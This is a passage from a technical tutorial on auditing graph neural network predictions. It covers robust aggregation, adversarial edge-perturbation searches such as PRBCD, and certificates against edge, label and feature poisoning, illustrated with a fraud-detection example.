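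The search becomes impractical with insertions or retraining. Testing all pairs of the roughly 46,000 possible insertions near the target would take about six months, even with fixed weights. With retraining, any edge in the graph may matter, and testing all 14.7 million pairs of Cora's existing edges at 6.33 seconds each would take about three years. An auditor could instead retrain for each of the 1,225 pairs among the 50 edges with the largest estimated influence, which would take a little over two hours. Adding some edges that share a neighbour or a route with those 50 might reveal interactions that the ranking missed.

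## Breakdown points, attack searches and certificates for large perturbations

An influence audit can name changes that do not flip the prediction, or miss changes that do. Recomputing the margin with the named changes applied reveals the first error. Finding a missed set of changes requires a wider search, and showing that no such set exists requires a proof.

A designer can also try to build a network in which a few edits cannot do much damage. Hampel's breakdown point is relevant to this goal.

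### Averages that resist outliers

Each edge inserted at a node adds an input to the average that a GCN computes there. A mean has a breakdown point of 0, so a single neighbour with unbounded hidden values could move the node's representation arbitrarily far. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) shows an attacked node where outliers made up only about a quarter of the inputs but pulled the average outside the region spanned by the original inputs.

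They replaced the mean with a smooth version of the medoid, which is the input with the smallest total distance to all the others. If $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the inputs to the average, their Soft Medoid is

$$t(X)=\sum_{i} s_i\,x_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_j\|x_j-x_i\|\right)}{\sum_q\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_j\|x_j-x_q\|\right)}.$$

Inputs far from the rest get little weight, and the temperature $T$ controls how little. The result approaches the medoid as $T$ approaches zero and the mean as $T$ grows.

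For any fixed $T$, the Soft Medoid has a breakdown point of about 1/2. To see why, put $n-m$ clean inputs at one point and $m$ outliers together at a distance $p$. A clean input has a total distance of $mp$ to the others, and an outlier has $(n-m)p$. The weight of an outlier relative to a clean input is therefore

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(n-2m)\,p}{T}\right).$$

If the clean inputs are in the majority, an outlier's weight in the Soft Medoid shrinks exponentially as its value $p$ grows, so its effect on the result tends to zero. With three clean inputs at 0 and $T=1$, one outlier at 10 moves the mean by 2.5 and the Soft Medoid by less than a hundred-millionth. With two clean inputs at 0 and two outliers at $p$, all the weights are equal and the Soft Medoid moves by $p/2$, which grows without limit as $p$ does.

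*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* later introduced the Soft Median, which takes less computation. Let $\bar x$ be the ordinary median of each coordinate and $d$ the number of coordinates. The Soft Median paper sets the weights to

$$s_i=\frac{\exp\left(-\|\bar x-x_i\|/(T\sqrt d)\right)}{\sum_q\exp\left(-\|\bar x-x_q\|/(T\sqrt d)\right)}.$$

This needs one distance per input instead of one per pair of inputs, and the breakdown point is the same.

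### The maximum-bias curve

The breakdown point gives only the amount of contamination at which the damage becomes unlimited. The maximum-bias curve gives the largest possible damage at every smaller amount:

$$B(\varepsilon)=\sup_G\big\|T(F)-T\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon G\big)\big\|,$$

where $T$ is again an estimate, $F$ the clean distribution and $G$ any distribution of bad data. The exact shifts of the median calculated earlier, such as 0.431 at 25% contamination, are points on this curve. For a well-behaved estimate like the median, the slope of the curve at zero is the gross-error sensitivity.

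Geisler and colleagues proved that the Soft Medoid's maximum bias is finite when fewer than half of the points are outliers, but they did not derive its size. They measured the bias in simulations with 50 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution. With outliers at a distance of 1,000, the Soft Medoid at a high temperature had less bias than the medoid because it averaged the clean points. With outliers at a distance of 10, a high temperature could give more bias if there were many outliers.

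Moderate outliers can therefore do more damage than extreme ones. In the example with three clean inputs and one outlier, the largest shift is 0.055, when the outlier is at about 0.55. This shift is bounded, unlike the mean's, but it would still flip a prediction with a margin of 0.05.

Breakdown points are of limited use in auditing graph neural networks. An attacker who adds edges has to choose among nodes with bounded features, so nothing moves to infinity. But a prediction flips as soon as its margin crosses zero, which can happen far below the breakdown point. The breakdown point also measures tolerance to bad inputs, whereas deleting an edge removes a good input.

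Nodes with few links are also vulnerable because an attacker can match or outnumber their clean inputs. A node with one link has two inputs, counting itself, so two inserted neighbours are enough if all the weights are equal. With a GCN's unequal weights, the guarantee requires the clean inputs to have more total weight than the bad ones. The suspicious account in the fraud example has four clean inputs, but three new accounts with no other links would outweigh them, largely because the marketplace's weight is small.

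### Measured gains

Geisler and colleagues combined the Soft Medoid with graph diffusion, which gives low-degree nodes more inputs by adding weighted links to nodes several steps away. They tested the result with randomised smoothing, a method that classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a vote. If one class wins by a large enough margin, then with high probability no set of just a few edits can change the winner.

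The table gives the average number of insertions, and separately of deletions, that a correct prediction on Cora-ML is certified to withstand.

| Network | Accuracy | Insertions | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.3% | 0.25 | 5.37 |
| GCN with diffusion | 83.5% | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| Diffusion and medoid | 72.4% | 0.73 | 6.28 |
| Diffusion and Soft Medoid, $T=1$ | 82.3% | 0.66 | 5.70 |
| Diffusion and Soft Medoid, $T=0.2$ | 77.0% | 0.89 | 6.31 |

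At $T=1$ the network matched the GCN's accuracy and more than doubled the certified number of insertions, but even the most robust version averaged less than one certified insertion. For low-degree nodes, the sum of the certified shares over all budgets rose by a factor of up to eight. These guarantees apply to the voting classifier, so an auditor cannot use them for a deployed network that classifies the graph once.

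The Soft Median also did well against actual attacks. Attacks that changed 10% of Cora-ML's edges reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, but reduced the accuracy of a network with diffusion and the Soft Median only from 82.4% to 75.2%. On a citation graph with 111 million nodes, building the same defence into a network designed for large graphs reduced the attacker's success rate from about 90% to 30% when the attacker could change a quarter as many edges as the target node had.

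The attacks on Cora-ML were designed for an undefended GCN, however, and then applied to the defended networks.

### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the defence it targets. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) designed such attacks for seven defences, including the Soft Median. These attacks reduced robustness, measured by the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of edits, by an average of 40% compared with attacks transferred from a GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN with well-chosen settings.

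SVD-GCN, which replaces the adjacency matrix with a simpler approximation to remove suspicious edges, failed worst. Its accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% after attacks on only 2% of the edges. Robust averaging kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than its designers had reported. Deleting edges was disproportionately effective against the Soft Median, which is consistent with its breakdown point being about added outliers.

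The attacks also show why a zero gradient is poor evidence of safety. The Soft Median network filters out some edges before averaging, so those edges have zero gradient. Mujkanovic and colleagues removed the filter while searching for edits and restored it to test the edits they found. Their most effective attack on single nodes mostly avoided gradients. At each step it tried every possible single edit and kept the most damaging one, which is the same idea as rescoring by exact effects after each removal.

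### Searching with continuous edits

Trying every edit at every step is impractical on a large graph. Projected randomised block coordinate descent (PRBCD), which *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* introduced, searches many combinations with far less memory. It gives each candidate pair of nodes a value between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the pair alone and 1 inserts a missing edge or deletes an existing one. PRBCD works as follows:

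1. Draw a random block of candidate pairs and set their values to 0.
2. Run the network on the partly edited graph and change the values in the direction that does the most damage.
3. Reduce the values if their sum exceeds the permitted number of edits.
4. Discard the pairs whose values are zero, or at least the lowest half of the block, and draw new pairs to replace them. Return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, stop drawing new pairs and refine the remaining values.
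6. Treat each value as the probability of making that edit, sample several sets of whole edits within the budget, and keep the most damaging set.

Like CF-GNNExplainer, PRBCD recalculates the gradient as the graph changes, so it can account for interactions between edits. Results on the fractional graphs may still be misleading, so the auditor must recompute the margin with the final whole edits.

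The margin is a suitable measure of damage to a single target. When an attack covers a whole graph, maximizing the average cross-entropy loss wastes edits on nodes that the model already misclassifies. In one test on Pubmed, using a loss that counted only correctly classified nodes reduced accuracy by twice as much.

The table compares PRBCD with SGA, an attack that uses an SGC as a stand-in for the GCN and searches only part of the graph. It gives the share of targets whose predictions each attack flipped in a GCN with fixed weights. The budget is the number of edits divided by the target's number of links.

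| Dataset | Budget | PRBCD | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 0.25 | 38% | 36% |
| Cora-ML | 0.5 | 65% | 51% |
| Cora-ML | 1 | 96% | 82% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.25 | 92% | 58% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.5 | 100% | 90% |

An auditor relying on SGA would have considered many of these targets safe even though the permitted number of edits could flip their predictions. The edits PRBCD found also tended to work after retraining. On Cora-ML, retraining on the edited graphs raised PRBCD's success rate at a budget of 0.5 from 65% to 79%.

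If an attack flips a prediction with $k$ edits, the smallest set of edits that flips it has at most $k$ edits. The auditor can try to shrink the attack's set by undoing its edits one at a time and keeping only those needed for the flip.

A failed attack doesn't prove that no successful attack exists. PRBCD as described above would miss the two redundant edges in the earlier example, because both gradients are zero at the start. Starting the search from a partly edited graph could help. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that such starts sometimes strengthened a related attack that differentiates through training.

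### Proving that no edit works

A certificate has to cover every permitted graph, including those that no search would try. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, produced the first certificates for graph neural networks against changes to edges. They cover networks that score each node from its own features and then average the scores using personalised PageRank. The weights come from a random walk that starts at the target, continues to a neighbour with probability $\alpha$ at each step, and otherwise stops. If $\pi_t(v)$ is the probability that a walk from $t$ stops at $v$, the margin of class $y$ over a rival $c$ is

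$$M_t=\sum_v \pi_t(v)\,\big(H_{v,y}-H_{v,c}\big),$$

where $H$ holds the class scores before averaging. The trained weights stay fixed, so $H$ does not change, and the attacker can change only the walk.

The threat model divides the possible directed edges into fixed ones and fragile ones, which the attacker may include or leave out. A local budget limits the number of edits to the edges leaving each node, and an optional global budget limits the total. An undirected link counts as two directed edges. Letting the attacker edit each direction separately makes a certificate harder to obtain, but any certificate obtained this way also holds for undirected edits within the same budgets.

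With only local budgets, there is an efficient way to find the worst graph exactly. Let $r_v=H_{v,c}-H_{v,y}$ be the support for the rival at node $v$, and let $x_v$ be the expected total support that a walk collects from $v$ onwards. Then

$$x_v=r_v+\alpha\cdot(\text{average of } x \text{ over the nodes that } v \text{ links to}),$$

and the margin equals $-(1-\alpha)\,x_t$. The attacker therefore wants to raise $x_t$. The algorithm solves for $x$ and compares the end of each fragile edge with the current average at its start. Adding an edge helps the attacker if its end is above the average, and deleting one helps if its end is below. At each node the algorithm makes the most helpful edits that the local budget allows, solves for $x$ again, and repeats until the choice of edits no longer changes.

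For example, suppose the target has $r_t=0$ and links to three nodes with $x$ values of −6, −2 and 1, which edits elsewhere cannot change. The average is −2.33, so the prediction is safe on the original graph. The algorithm first deletes the link to −6, which raises the average to −0.5. Since −2 is below this new average, the next round deletes that link too, which raises the average to 1 and flips the prediction. Deleting only the link to −2 from the original graph would have lowered the average to −2.5 and strengthened the prediction.

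The best edits are the same for every target, so one run for each pair of classes gives the worst-case margins of all nodes. A positive worst-case margin certifies the node's prediction. If the margin is negative, the run also produces an edited graph that flips the prediction.

A global budget makes the exact problem NP-hard, so Bojchevski and Günnemann solve a relaxed linear program that gives a lower bound on the worst-case margin. A positive bound certifies the prediction. If the bound is negative, the auditor can test the edits in the program's solution, but this may not settle whether the prediction is robust.

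The share of nodes certified depends heavily on the edit budget. In the experiments, a node with $d$ links could undergo up to $\max(d-11+s,\,0)$ edits, where $s$ is the attack strength. At $s=6$, this allows no edits to nodes with five or fewer links, and Cora-ML averages only 2.8 directed edges per node. A high certified share at low strengths is therefore weak evidence of robustness to changes at low-degree nodes. The experiments also kept a spanning tree fixed so that the graph stayed connected.

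Within these limits, they certified significantly more nodes against deletions alone than against both deletions and insertions. Training the network to keep its worst-case margins positive increased the certified share by about 13% at $s=10$. The same method covers a form of label propagation in which a labelled node's prediction can differ from its label. This form was significantly less robust than the PageRank network. The method does not cover an ordinary GCN, which applies a ReLU between rounds of averaging.

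### Certificates when the model is retrained

If the weights may respond to the changes, a certificate has to describe every model that training could produce. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, did this for changes to training labels. They used the fact that training becomes simpler to describe as a network's hidden layers grow infinitely wide. A fixed table of similarities between nodes, called the neural tangent kernel, then determines the result. With a suitable loss and two classes, the trained network's score for node $t$ is

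$$p_t=\sum_{i=1}^m y_i\,a_i\,Q_{ti},$$

where $y_i$ is the label (+1 or −1) of training node $i$, $Q_{ti}$ is its similarity to $t$, and training chooses the weights $a_i$ between 0 and a constant.

The certificate is computed by searching over all permitted labels, with the weights required to be optimal for the labels chosen. Sabanayagam and colleagues write the optimality conditions as linear constraints with three binary variables for each training label, so a standard solver can find the lowest margin exactly. If this margin is negative, the solution contains a set of label changes that flips the prediction. Increasing the budget step by step until the margin first becomes negative gives the smallest such set.

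The test used the two largest classes of Cora-ML, with 20 training labels. The table gives the share of 50 test nodes that keep their predictions when an attacker chooses one set of label changes to alter as many of those predictions as possible. The last row is for a network that ignores the graph.

| Network | 1 label changed | 2 labels | 3 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% |
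| SGC | 88.8% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| No graph | 66.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% |

An audit of one account needs a stricter guarantee than an audit of the whole test set, because the attacker can choose which labels to change to target that account. With four label changes, Sabanayagam and colleagues could not certify any individual prediction, although more than 40% of predictions survived any single attack on the whole test set. The exact method works only on graphs up to about the size of Cora-ML or CiteSeer.

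The guarantee averages over random starting weights, so it does not depend on a single training run, a dependence that makes retraining effects hard to define. But it is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For finite networks, it holds with high probability if the layers are wide enough, and a GCN with 16 hidden units is unlikely to be wide enough.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) presents QPCert, a related method that covers small changes to node features. QPCert uses the same kernel but replaces its entries with upper and lower bounds, so it can fail to certify a safe prediction. It certified some predictions even when the attacker could alter the features of every labelled node. Comparison with actual attacks showed that the bounds were tight for small feature changes and looser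 for large ones. Neither kernel method covers changes to edges.

Voting among models can certify a prediction against changes to edges. Suppose a designer divides the training data so that each change affects only one of 50 models, and the models vote 32 to 18 for the predicted class. Each change can move at most one vote, which reduces the lead of 14 by at most two. Any six changes therefore leave a lead of at least two, which certifies the prediction against them.

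Dividing a graph's labels in this way leaves each model with very few. On Cora, 140 labels split among 50 models would give each about three. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) attributes the failure of earlier voting certificates on graphs to this sparsity. Its method, ST-GPA, adds predicted labels before training the models. It provides the first effective certificates for node classification against both label and edge changes. Its certified robustness is better than that of earlier methods on several benchmarks, and its accuracy is competitive. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) aims for a broader guarantee, against arbitrary changes to the edges, nodes and features of the training graphs.

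| Certificate | Permitted changes | Weights | Model covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bojchevski and Günnemann | Edges | Fixed | PageRank network, a form of label propagation |
| Sabanayagam and colleagues | Training labels | Retrained | Very wide networks |
| QPCert | Node features, within a set distance | Retrained | Very wide networks |
| ST-GPA | Training labels or edges | Retrained | A voting ensemble |

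None of these would certify the payment company's existing GCN against an edge deletion followed by retraining. The company could switch to a voting ensemble, but the certificate would then apply to the ensemble's prediction instead of the GCN prediction that prompted the audit.

### Combining the methods on one account

Suppose an auditor wants the smallest flipping set for another account that the model flags as fraudulent. The model is an SGC with one round of plain averaging and fixed weights. The account's fraud score minus its legitimate score is 1, and the same differences for its five partners are 5, 4, 3, −1 and −2. The margin is the average of all six numbers, 1.67. The auditor may delete any of the five links or insert links to other accounts, whose differences are all at least −6.

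Ranking deletions by influence puts the partners with 5, 4 and 3 first. Deleting all three would lower the margin by an estimated 1.17, to 0.50, which suggests that the flag would remain. No other deletion is estimated to lower the margin, so an auditor who relied only on these estimates would report that no set of deletions flips the prediction.

| Step | Result | What the auditor can conclude |
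|---|---|---|
| Influence ranking | Estimated margin of 0.50 after three deletions | These three links are worth testing |
| Exact recomputation in ranked order | Margins of 1.00, 0.25 and −0.67 | Three deletions flip the prediction |
| Rescoring after each deletion | The same three links | The search found nothing smaller |
| Attack search with insertions | Margin of −0.17 after deleting the link to 5 and adding one to −6 | The smallest flipping set has at most two edits |
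| Certificate for one edit | Margin of at least 0.57 | The smallest flipping set has exactly two edits |

The certificate is simple here because the prediction flips only if the edits lower the sum of the six numbers from 10 to below zero. A deletion can lower the sum by at most 5 and an insertion by at most 6, so any single edit leaves it at 4 or more. The certificate therefore gives a lower bound of two on the number of edits needed to flip the prediction. The attack gives an upper bound of two, so the minimum is exactly two for this model and these permitted edits.

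The upper bound from an attack and the lower bound from a certificate often differ. If an attack succeeds with seven edits and a certificate covers any two, the smallest set of edits that flips the prediction contains between three and seven. The auditor can narrow this range with a stronger attack or a tighter certificate, but should not report seven as the minimum.

For a two-layer GCN with fixed weights, the exhaustive testing described earlier can replace a specialised certificate when the budget is small.

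If the company will retrain its GCN, the auditor has to retrain it for each candidate set of links, preferably from several starting points. If a set flips the prediction in 18 of 20 runs, that is good evidence that the prediction depends on those links. If no tested set flips it, the auditor can report which sets they tested and how, but cannot certify the prediction against untested sets.
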